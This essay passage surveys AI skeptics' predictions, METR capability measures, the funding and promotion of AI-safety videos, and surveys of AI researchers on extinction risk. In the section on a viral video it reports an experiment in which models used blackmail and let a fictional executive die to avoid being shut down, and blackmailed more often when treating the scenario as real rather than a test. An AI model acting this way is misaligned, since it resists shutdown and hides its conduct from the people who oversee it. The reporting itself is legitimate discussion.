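The second step, about errors, is stronger because small errors add up over a long task. Suppose an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, gets each step right 99 times in 100. It will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. But if it can test its work and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its error rate falls to one step in 1,000 and it finishes about 90 percent of jobs correctly, even though the underlying model is as fallible as before.

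In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls pointing out in 2024 that AI wrote fairly decent code if someone kept running it until the program compiled and passed its tests. Luu is a programmer who also writes about failed predictions by enthusiasts, and he says he has no particular financial interest in AI companies.

This method depends on having a test. Software and mathematics often provide one, but there is no quick way to check a legal argument or a stock count without redoing the work. Starbucks withdrew an AI inventory tool because it kept hallucinating, according to Garbage Day's *The bubble is getting a lot bubblier, folks*. The most defensible version of the capability argument is therefore that progress will be uneven, fast where a machine can check the answer and slow elsewhere. That is only partly reassuring, because hacking also has a clear test, which is whether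 the attacker gets in.

*The AI Con* goes further and says that what companies are developing as AI "does not work" for most people on earth. The Philosophical Salon objects that the book spends hundreds of pages on harm done by the same tools, including to writers and translators who have lost work to them. The two claims can partly be reconciled, since an employer may replace a translator with a worse but cheaper tool. But the tool's output still has to be good enough for somebody to accept, which a Magic 8 Ball's would not be.

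### "Something Big Is Happening"

The case against the skeptics reached its largest audience in February 2026, when the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published the essay "Something Big Is Happening", which reportedly drew more than 80 million views. Shumer argued that AI had crossed a threshold and could now help create systems that improve themselves. He wrote that one of the newest models made intelligent decisions and had something that felt "like judgment. Like taste."

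Zitron published an annotated copy of Shumer's essay. He accepted that coding models can test products and fix some bugs, but objected to Shumer's implication that they did this without human input and got it right "every time (or ever!)". In Forbes, Paulo Carvão thought some of the advice was sound but that the essay read at times like a sales pitch, because it told people to pay for the most advanced AI tools as insurance against becoming obsolete. Dan Milmo and Aisha Down noted in The Guardian that Shumer had once announced a model as the world's top open-source model, "which it was not".

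Shumer's history is a good reason not to take his word for what a model can do, but it can't show that he was wrong, just as the motives of people who warn of extinction can't show that they are wrong. Ari Colaprete addressed the claim itself in his reply. He described a language model as a writing machine that does everything through text, and said that if developers train it to produce text that performs a function, it will tend to succeed, "even with vast intricacy". He accepted the skeptics' description of how the models work but rejected the conclusion that they can't do much.

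Shumer then told CNBC his core message was that workers should start experimenting with AI tools. That is sensible advice, and much more modest than a claim about machines that improve themselves. His original evidence was mostly his own experience with a model, which can't show how often the model fails for other people.

### Tests and workplaces

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has a more systematic measure, called the 50 percent time horizon. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

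Zitron said in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". That month, METR listed time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20 percent, but the horizon had still grown more than fourfold in nine months.

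The measure has serious limits. A system that fails half the time needs somebody to check its work, which supports Zitron's objection to Shumer. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Even Luu, one of Zitron's harshest critics, doesn't think the measure is meaningful at all.

The change in mathematics is even larger. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't perfectly comparable because Epoch had corrected or removed many faulty problems in between, but those changes can't plausibly account for most of the rise.

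Zitron told an interviewer in June 2026 that such tests "are rigged", because companies train their models to do well on them (IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*). He conceded that the models "might be better at coding", but said nobody could measure what businesses got back for their money. Companies do have a reason to train for famous tests, so it makes sense to look also at evidence from workplaces, which supports his view much more than the test results do.

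The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Firms that already had gains may have made larger ones, but if the new agents were transforming ordinary businesses, we would expect that share to have risen.

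Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software development, where AI should help most. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A team that writes code faster still has to decide what to build, review the code and find people who want the product. The study is good evidence against counting lines of code as progress, but it doesn't show that the models can't write code.

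These results are consistent if AI improved quickly at tasks but was slow to change how organisations work. Improvement at tasks matters more for extinction risk, because using AI to attack a power grid doesn't depend on the software being a commercial success.

### Predictions and outcomes

Zitron's critics have examined his record at length. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026), compared his articles from 2024 with those from 2026. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying whether they should be right or wrong, then read the linked articles and removed predictions that nobody could check. The list wasn't a random sample, and Luu expects his own article to contain errors.

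The table adds two predictions by other people. Bender's list of publications, *Media*, includes the one she and Hanna wrote for WIRED about 2026.

| Date | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Zitron | AI has "three quarters to prove itself before the apocalypse comes" | Wrong. OpenAI says it was taking in $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024 |
| March 2024 | Zitron | "Hallucinations are not going away" | Right that they persist, wrong that they would keep AI at its 2024 level |
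| July 2024 | Conover's video | Companies will soon run out of new data to improve their models | Wrong as a limit on progress. Luu notes that developers can generate training data |
| Summer 2024 | Zitron | Generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing" | Wrong, on METR's figures and on FrontierMath |
| Before August 2025 | Zitron | AI companies will raise prices and limit use | Right, by his own account |
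| By November 2025 | Zitron | The coding company Cursor will sell cheaply, and $10 billion isn't plausible | Wrong. It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
| By November 2025 | Zitron | The bubble will pop "no later than Q2 2026" | Wrong. In June 2026 he said it was in its "desperation phase" |
| December 2025 | Hanna and Bender | AI's productivity gains will prove an illusion | Partly right for profits and software releases, too strong for coding |

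Zitron's correct prediction about prices came from his financial analysis. He had argued that companies sold AI for less than it cost to run, so they would have to charge more. He told IT Brew that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic moved business customers from flat fees to usage-based charges, and that some customers went from paying a couple of hundred dollars per employee to $1,500 or more. Garbage Day reports that two Uber executives complained about AI's cost that spring.

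His confidence is harder to defend. He said Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive deserved to lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue then grew by 22 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Luu's figures.

DSHR's Blog (2026) gives one reason to be careful with the technology companies' reported profits. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion in gains from outside their ordinary business in the first quarter of 2026, much of it unrealized, and this raised the earnings of the S&P 500 by about 12 percent. But Luu used revenue and operating profit, which exclude such gains, so the gains don't affect his answer about Meta.

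Luu is also fair to Zitron about a prediction that hostile readers often misquote. Zitron said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, not that it would certainly collapse within two years. OpenAI raised the money, but Luu gives Zitron no credit, because almost any company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other.

Other predictions are still open. In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron (2025) mocked *AI 2027* as the work of people who "can't even commit to a prediction", although *AI 2027* gives dates, and then declined to give a strict timeline of his own. He listed events that he thought would have to happen for the bubble to burst, including the collapse of CoreWeave, which builds data centres for AI, and of either OpenAI or Anthropic. He also thought a stock market listing would be "nigh-on impossible" for either laboratory. By early November 2026 neither laboratory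 had collapsed, and Anthropic had produced an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public.

### How much money is there?

Piper thinks Zitron began with a reasonable argument and failed to update it. In 2024 he argued that AI was expensive and not very useful, so the companies would run out of money unless it improved a great deal. AI has since improved, and she estimates that the cost of matching GPT-4 has fallen to about a thousandth of what it was. She says that by April 2026 he was relying increasingly on accusations of fraud.

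OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was bringing in $2 billion a month. Zitron suspected that it was counting free use as sales, but admitted that he had no proof. In July he published "Let AI Burn", arguing that the whole AI bubble depends on OpenAI. According to cnyes' *大空頭1.5萬字長文引爭論*, a Chinese republication of the essay, he cites accounts that put OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, or $1.9 billion a month, close to the figure he had doubted.

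The same accounts also support his case. They show that OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss was even larger, at $38.5 billion, but it used up only about $9 billion in cash that year, so the net loss makes OpenAI look closer to running out of money than it was.

Zitron has also made mistakes in his own arithmetic. Luu reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee checked a spreadsheet behind Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which had seemed to show something suspicious. The spreadsheet counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months as one, and another reader found a 30 February in it. Anthropic's figures added up once Lee corrected the mistakes.

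Two of Zitron's estimates can be compared with reported revenue. He told Vanity Fair that language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry without the "insane financialization", according to Heer's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*. He also said that companies renting out AI computing power need at least $200 billion a year in revenue to make sense (IT Brew's *‘Complete hogwash’*). In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported combined sales at a rate of just over $50 billion a year. By September, Reuters and Axios reports citing unnamed sources put the total closer to $135 billion.

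So the reported sales are well above his estimate of the industry's natural size but below what he thinks the data centres need. The comparison is rough, because an annual rate is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, and because laboratories can pay for computing with investors' money. Even so, a skeptic can accept the published revenue and still doubt that the investment will pay off.

Piper describes a better argument of this kind. Epoch AI found that OpenAI made money from running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. If competition keeps forcing companies to replace models that early, one or more of the companies could go bankrupt even with hundreds of millions of satisfied users. A commenter whom Tsai quotes adds that customers may switch to cheaper models that anyone can download. Both arguments can be right even if nobody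 is lying about revenue.

### A bubble isn't the same as safety

Zitron doubts AI's danger as well as its business prospects. In 2024 he listed the idea that "AI will kill us all" among Altman's fanciful claims. The writer Cory Doctorow warns of an economic catastrophe instead. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, Doctorow (2025) recalls answering yes when a student asked whether a third of the stock market depended on AI companies that couldn't become profitable, and whether the crash would take the whole economy with it. Farah (2026) interviewed him for Salon in *AI doomerism is misplaced*, under a headline dismissing the fear of AI and offering an explanation of how to pop the bubble.

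Whether AI is a financial bubble is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. In a bubble, investors pay more for companies than the companies will earn. Danger depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. Piper compares AI companies with the internet companies of the late 1990s. The pet supplies shop Pets.com failed, but the internet still became as important as investors had imagined. Nuclear weapons are dangerous even though they have never had to make a profit. Luu argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, the models they had already built would still change society.

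A skeptic who argues that AI is safe because it is a bubble needs a further premise, such as that the companies lose money because their products don't work. That would explain both the losses and the lack of danger. It was a reasonable guess in early 2024, but it fits 2026 badly, when customers were paying for AI and the companies were spending even more on the next model.

A better argument is that nobody has yet built a system that could kill everyone, and if building one would take ever larger sums, a crash that cut off the money would delay the danger. This is plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on investors, but less so for Google, whose parent company made $129 billion in operating profit in 2025, or for a government that wanted the technology for its army.

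The chips would also survive a crash. Zitron says the processors in AI data centres have almost no use outside generative AI. If he is right, bankrupt companies would have to sell them cheaply to whoever still wanted to run AI models. Doctorow also expects the technology to outlast the companies.

A person can therefore hold both beliefs. Piper thinks the race between OpenAI and Anthropic could bankrupt the loser, but says she doesn't lose much sleep over it "unless the companies invent an AI that can kill us all". A safety advocate might hope Zitron is right about the industry's finances, since a crash could slow the AI labs more than the 2023 pause letter did.

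## 2025 to mid-2026: how videos about AI danger are paid for and promoted

Donors to AI safety groups had long concentrated on influential institutions. In 2025 and 2026, while Zitron and other skeptics were building audiences, several safety groups also set out to reach the general public by funding small video channels and paying large ones. Andrea Miotti, founder of the British nonprofit ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap" and that the public gets much of its information from creators.

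### The channels

Robert Miles has made videos about AI safety for about ten years, on his own channel and for Computerphile, a channel about computing. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch collected figures on Miles and several other creators for Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and he says essentially all of them thought of Miles first. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Abramovitch met most of the people he asked at places where San Francisco's AI safety crowd gathers, so their answers are better evidence of how well known Miles is around the field than of how well known he is elsewhere.

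Rational Animations makes animated films about AI. Species, run by Drew Spartz, has more than 300,000 subscribers. Spartz used to cover developments in the AI industry but has moved toward stories about how a superhuman AI might take over the world. AI in Context, which belongs to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the *AI 2027* forecast in its first big video.

In a late 2026 episode of his talk show Doom Debates, Shapira talked for almost two hours with Sophie and Jess, two Hollywood producers who started the podcast Artificial Insanity after AI unsettled their industry. He asked both for their p(doom) and described how he expects AI to take over. Sophie partly disagreed, saying she thought people would die, "but I don't think it will wipe us out".

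The trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* got 5.8 million views on YouTube. It prominently features Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. Ladish also appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders. He decided to work on communication because he thought there was now plenty of research but too few people explaining it.

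### Who pays

Most of the specialist channels don't earn enough from advertising to operate and rely on donations. Rational Animations has received about $4.4 million in grants, including $2.8 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from a fund connected to FTX. Doom Debates asks its audience for money, and the notes to the episode with Sophie and Jess also link to a donation page for PauseAI's US branch.

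ControlAI pays to reach other people's audiences. When the Inquirer reported on the campaign in April 2026, all the 2025 and 2026 videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had a total of just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration on YouTube had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million.

We would need to know what ControlAI paid to judge whether this was good value. Spartz gave a rough estimate of prices in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of Chen and Abramovitch's study. He wrote that a creator could expect $30,000 to $70,000 from sponsors for a video with a million views, though he stressed that the range was uncertain. At that rate, 1.8 million views would cost $54,000 to $126,000. A sponsor that supplies the subject of a whole episode might pay more than one that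 buys a short advertisement in the middle.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, started a digital media accelerator in 2025. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million a year, or about 1 percent of what the Leading the Future super PAC network says it raised in 2025.

The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60 percent of what they publish has to be about AI's effects on society. Creators choose what opinions to express, and a video about automation at work counts just as much as one about catastrophe. The dozen or so people who finished the programme in Berkeley in spring 2026 included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly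 covers work and jobs for an audience that is about 70 percent women.

The fellowship's closing event was less neutral. In its panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe, Ladish advised dropping the technical vocabulary and telling them, "I think we might all die." People who apply for such a fellowship are also probably more open to the message than most creators. But some of the videos the groups pay for explain how to measure AI progress or describe existing systems that behaved unexpectedly, rather than predicting doom.

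### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Spartz, who was on the same panel, described how he rescued a video that had flopped. The video covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder" because of a detail he found in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

According to Fortune (2025), most of the models in Anthropic's experiment took actions that led to the simulated death of a company executive when the scenario combined a threat to replace the model with a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. So "murder" refers to something Anthropic found, but the executive was fictional and nobody was in danger.

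The video's source list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, quotes the script's claim that an AI model "LITERALLY tried to MURDER a company employee". The employee was fictional, so "literally" is wrong. A later line says that Claude Opus "left the human to die" more than half the time, which is less dramatic and closer to Fortune's description. The list cites a Newsweek article about AI killing humans to avoid shutdown as the source for the murder claim, so the detail had already made the news.

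People who saw only the title learned that an AI had tried to kill someone, but the rest of the video was more careful. The list gives a source and a time in the video for each claim. The script also reports that instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private lives reduced the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent, and that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of cases when it treated the scenario as real, compared with 6.5 percent when it treated the scenario as a test.

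We can't be sure the new title caused the success, because Spartz changed just one video and YouTube may recommend an old video more widely for other reasons. His explanation is plausible, though, and matches what he told the other creators about stories of AI disaster, which he said evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

A hit like this also makes money. Spartz reported in the forum comments that YouTube ads earned him about $4 for every thousand views of a ten-minute video and $7 for a 40-minute one. At those rates, 10 million views would bring in between $40,000 and $70,000. By September 2025 he had spent about $100,000 on all his channel's videos, not counting his own time. The ad income gives him a financial reason to choose the more frightening title, even if he believes everything he says in his warnings.

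### How much viewing does a dollar buy?

Chen and Abramovitch wanted donors to be able to compare channels in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. Their unit is the viewer-minute, which is one minute of a video watched by one person. They adjust it for quality with this formula:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The three weights at the end stand for the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment with the donor's values:

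- **Qa** is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world and higher for someone with more influence or resources. Abramovitch suggests that it could reach a billion for an audience consisting only of the American president.
- **Qf** measures how well a minute conveys an important message, compared with an average minute of Miles's videos. If a donor would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is 0.25.
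- **Qm** runs from 1, for exactly the message the donor wants to spread, to −1, for its opposite.

A commenter on the forum applied the first half of the formula to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence, which had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total was 507,000 × 27 × 1/3, or 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. Shepherd had won a $20,000 prize for the film from the Future of Life Institute, and dividing by that amount gives about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar.

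The prize is only a stand-in for the film's cost, and the commenter didn't know whether it had covered Shepherd's time. If the film actually cost $60,000, the result falls to 76. The weights change the result even more. A donor who chose 5 for the audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.8 for the message would multiply 228 by 2 and get 456. Another who chose 2, 0.25 and 0.5 would multiply it by 0.25 and get 57. Neither would be wrong, because the weights describe what each donor values.

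Chen and Abramovitch concluded that good AI safety channels produce between 150 and 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They estimated that advertising an existing video on YouTube or running a Super Bowl commercial buys about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar, and that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy ten. The best results came from channels that earned some of their own money, including Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, and from well-made videos five to 30 minutes long.

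The table gives the cost of five channels. The last column comes from another forum commenter, who used Chen and Abramovitch's data but counted views instead of minutes.

| Channel | Cost up to September 2025 | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | $126,000 for one video, including staff time | 36 |
| Species | $200,000, half of it for Spartz's time | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, against $500,000 in revenue | 23 |
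| Robert Miles | About $1 million, including unpaid time | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

AI in Context is hard to assess because it had made only one big video, and a member of its team warned readers to expect later ones to do less well. Doom Debates came last, with about one view per dollar. Shapira replied that his show might keep growing exponentially, and that judging projects by their first year would also have given Nvidia a low score. This is a reasonable objection to measuring young channels by past views, but any new channel can make it, including those that will fail.

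Several of the study's original figures were badly wrong. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, pointed out that the study had undercounted the time people spent watching them. Using the cost that Abramovitch insisted on, he calculated 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of the study's 18. Miles reported 46 million viewer-minutes on his own channel, compared with the study's estimate of 32 million, and estimated another 97 million for his Computerphile videos. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Miles produced about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar by the study's numbers and nearly 480 by his own.

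The quality weights caused more arguments. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's longer YouTube interviews a combined weight of 0.2, and Trazzi thought they deserved 2.7. Abramovitch said income would be a decent, though imperfect, guide to an audience's value, which would make the average American worth seven average people. He thought this might be too controversial, and it also missed what he cared about, because he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami. His weights therefore favour videos that recruit future AI researchers over those that inform the public, and a donor who wants political change may need quite different ones.

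Some views also come from advertising. Trazzi wrote that certain podcasts pay YouTube to promote their episodes, and that a low number of likes often reveals this. An episode with 20,000 views would be expected to have 1,000 to 2,000 likes, so having only 50 suggests paid promotion. Abramovitch replied that a channel's costs include its advertising, so the comparison is still fair. That is true for minutes watched per dollar, but people probably watch a video less attentively if they didn't choose it.

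A more basic objection is that people can watch a video without changing what they believe or do. One commenter compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out without checking whether fewer people catch malaria. Others doubted that a viewer's hundredth minute is worth as much as the first. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes fell only slightly. He would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch an hour-long video than 100 million watch a two-minute one, although about 3.3 million people watching for an hour would match the shorter video's total minutes.

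A small channel can prompt more action than a much larger one. Siliconversations, which the Future of Life Institute funds, made a video that repeatedly urged viewers to email their political representatives through a ControlAI tool. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. Trazzi, who had talked to people at ControlAI, wrote that Siliconversations had generated many more emails than ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel. Email counts don't measure belief, since a viewer who worries about deepfakes might send the same email. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that mostly works through the press, surveys people before and after they see its material, which is a better test of whether they changed their minds.

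### Hank Green's sponsored video

ControlAI's best-known partner was Hank Green, who has made educational videos for nearly 20 years and has about 32 million subscribers across his YouTube channels. One of them, SciShow, has almost 8.5 million (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Green presented the sponsored episode, "We've Lost Control of AI", which encouraged viewers to contact politicians using ControlAI's tools.

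The most detailed attack was fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025). It first objects that ControlAI financed an episode about its own cause, whereas an ordinary sponsor pays for a short message inside a video the creator would have made anyway: "The video itself is the advertisement." The criticism is fair even if everything in the video was true, because viewers trust SciShow to choose its subjects for scientific reasons.

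The essay also pointed out that Green read out the 2023 Statement on AI Risk almost word for word but left out "extinction". The video's description left the word out too, although the ControlAI page it linked to used it three times. Green may have wanted to avoid frightening people. But both the statement and the sponsor's campaign are about extinction, so he left out the claim viewers most needed when deciding whether to join the campaign.

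The essay wrongly says that Green confused the Statement with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and that only the latter has several Nobel laureates among its signatories. Green was right to say that Nobel Prize winners had signed the Statement, because the signatories of the 2023 document include Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024.

The essay took some of its argument from Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs. Brown first criticised the SciShow episode, then extended his criticism to the science channels Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill in *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*. He says these channels present AI as a godlike force that will inevitably save or destroy humanity. He mainly objects that people can stop or regulate AI, that the technology isn't as new or as different as the channels claim, and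 that the idea that it will cause extinction is "unsupported nonsense".

Brown is right that AI development isn't inevitable, but ControlAI must agree, since it asks people to write to politicians. To show that AI isn't exceptional, he compares it with nuclear weapons, which took about six and a half years from the announcement of fission in January 1939 to the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, date from the 1940s. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who says that no technology has ever moved so fast, but it is little help in judging danger, since a technology that develops slowly can still become deadly.

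Brown's correction about a weapons test is more useful. He says SciShow described a test of Anthropic's Claude without making clear that the safeguards had been off. Testers have good reasons to switch them off when they want to learn what information a model contains, but a science programme should explain that the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could get from it.

Brown would have preferred SciShow to use the Red Lines document, which warns of disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations and doesn't mention extinction. He lists 11 Nobel laureates who signed it but not the 2023 Statement. But the Red Lines document fits poorly with his view that the industry exaggerates. It says that "AI could soon far surpass human capabilities" and puts engineered pandemics first in its list of risks.

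ControlAI once approached Brown about working together. He looked into the group and felt that it was "acting as a propaganda arm of the AI industry". The fromjason.xyz essay makes the same claim, and repeats the investors' argument that the licences ControlAI wants would protect large companies from open-source competitors. The essay offers no evidence that any AI company pays ControlAI, but it does call the group's funding opaque. ControlAI, a nonprofit that pays for other people's videos, could answer that criticism by publishing its donors' names.

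Green's own opinion was milder than his sponsor's. He told the Inquirer that he takes a range of views seriously but leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and admitted that he is very optimistic. He said he wanted to show his viewers a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with Sanders, with critics of AI companies' hype, and with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an essay, fromjason.xyz accused Green of gushing over Soares, but also wrote that Green kept asking questions Soares didn't seem to like.

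If Green leans toward thinking the idea of extinction is silly, it is fair to ask why he presented an episode paid for by a group that campaigns to prevent it. One defense is that someone can think companies are losing control of AI without expecting everyone to die. But viewers would have had trouble telling from the episode what he thought.

In the summer of 2026, fans noticed a phrase typical of chatbots, "I appreciate the pushback", in one of Green's videos. He apologised for using AI with the script and said he would produce less, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute was unrelated to the funding of the SciShow episode.

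### Money on the other side

Critics of the warnings also earn money from their audiences. Zitron has paying subscribers, and Bender and Hanna have a book to sell. YouTube's advertisers will pay for views of a video that debunks SciShow as readily as for views of SciShow. Chen and Abramovitch asked only safety channels for their accounts, so their study has no comparable figures for what critics make from subscriptions, advertising or merchandise. Critics have a similar incentive, however, because a critic who decided that the danger was real might lose subscribers who signed up to hear the warnings disputed.

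Companies and investors have reportedly paid creators too. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a WIRED investigation into Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the Leading the Future network. In the first phase of its campaign, influencers posted about family routines or personal productivity and spoke positively about American AI. Some labelled the posts as advertisements but didn't always say who had paid. In the second phase, marketing agencies offered creators thousands of dollars per video to warn about Chinese AI, and suggested scripts they could deliver while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

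Unlike that campaign, which promoted American AI, a second one apparently responded directly to the extinction warnings. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to share articles that favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The posts had appeared for more than a year and seemed to come through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. Most carried no sign of payment, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

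The payments are only probable, because the investigators inferred them from the posts and the links in them. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* states the payments as fact in its headline, but later says that nobody has shown a conclusive link between Nvidia and the campaigns. Urban Legend appeared to change its system for redirecting links after the investigators sent it their findings, which is suspicious but doesn't prove who paid whom. The investigation also came from an interested party, since Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI safety and transparency.

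If the findings are right, the influencers' followers were less able to judge the message than SciShow's viewers were, because they had no reason to think anyone had paid for the unlabelled posts mocking "doomers". Green's critics could name his sponsor, look up what it wanted and argue about it in public.

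## 2016 to 2026: what AI researchers say in surveys and in their own skeptical work

Creators on both sides of the argument cite experts. Hank Green's sponsored video and Carl Brown's reply to it each relied on a list of eminent signatories, but surveys are a better guide to what a typical AI researcher thinks. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, conducts the longest-running series.

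### Four surveys in eight years

Grace and her colleagues survey people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 they asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a probability for each of five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports medians of 20 percent for the best outcome and 5 percent for the worst. Many respondents doubted the argument, made famous by Bostrom, that AI would improve itself in a runaway loop. Half gave it at most a 40 percent chance of being broadly correct, and 29 percent gave it more than 60 percent.

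From 2022 the researchers also asked people more directly how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a way that was just as lasting and serious. The table shows the median answers to this question, except for 2016, where it shows the median for "extremely bad" outcomes. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

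| Date of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

AI Impacts didn't publish the fourth survey until September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report on it, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five conferences or in one journal. Of the 2,052 who replied, 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the extinction question was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave them at least a 25 percent chance.

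### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 164, so the mean is 16.4 percent. Nearly half of that total comes from one person. If the researcher who said 80 had said 20, the mean would fall to 10.4 percent and the median wouldn't change.

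The actual answers in 2023 were distributed similarly, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median as a consensus among researchers. In the example, only two of the ten researchers think the chance is 5 percent, and the other answers range from zero to 80 percent.

The example also helps explain why the median doubled between 2023 and 2024. People tend to give round numbers, so a few changed answers near the middle can move the median a long way. If the two researchers who said 5 had said 10, the median would rise from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean would rise only from 16.4 to 17.4. The actual mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3, so researchers as a group had become only a little more worried.

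### Who answers the surveys

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey never replied. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

Grace replied to this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid participants $50 so that people with no interest in the subject had a reason to answer. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so committed safety advocates can't have produced that result on their own.

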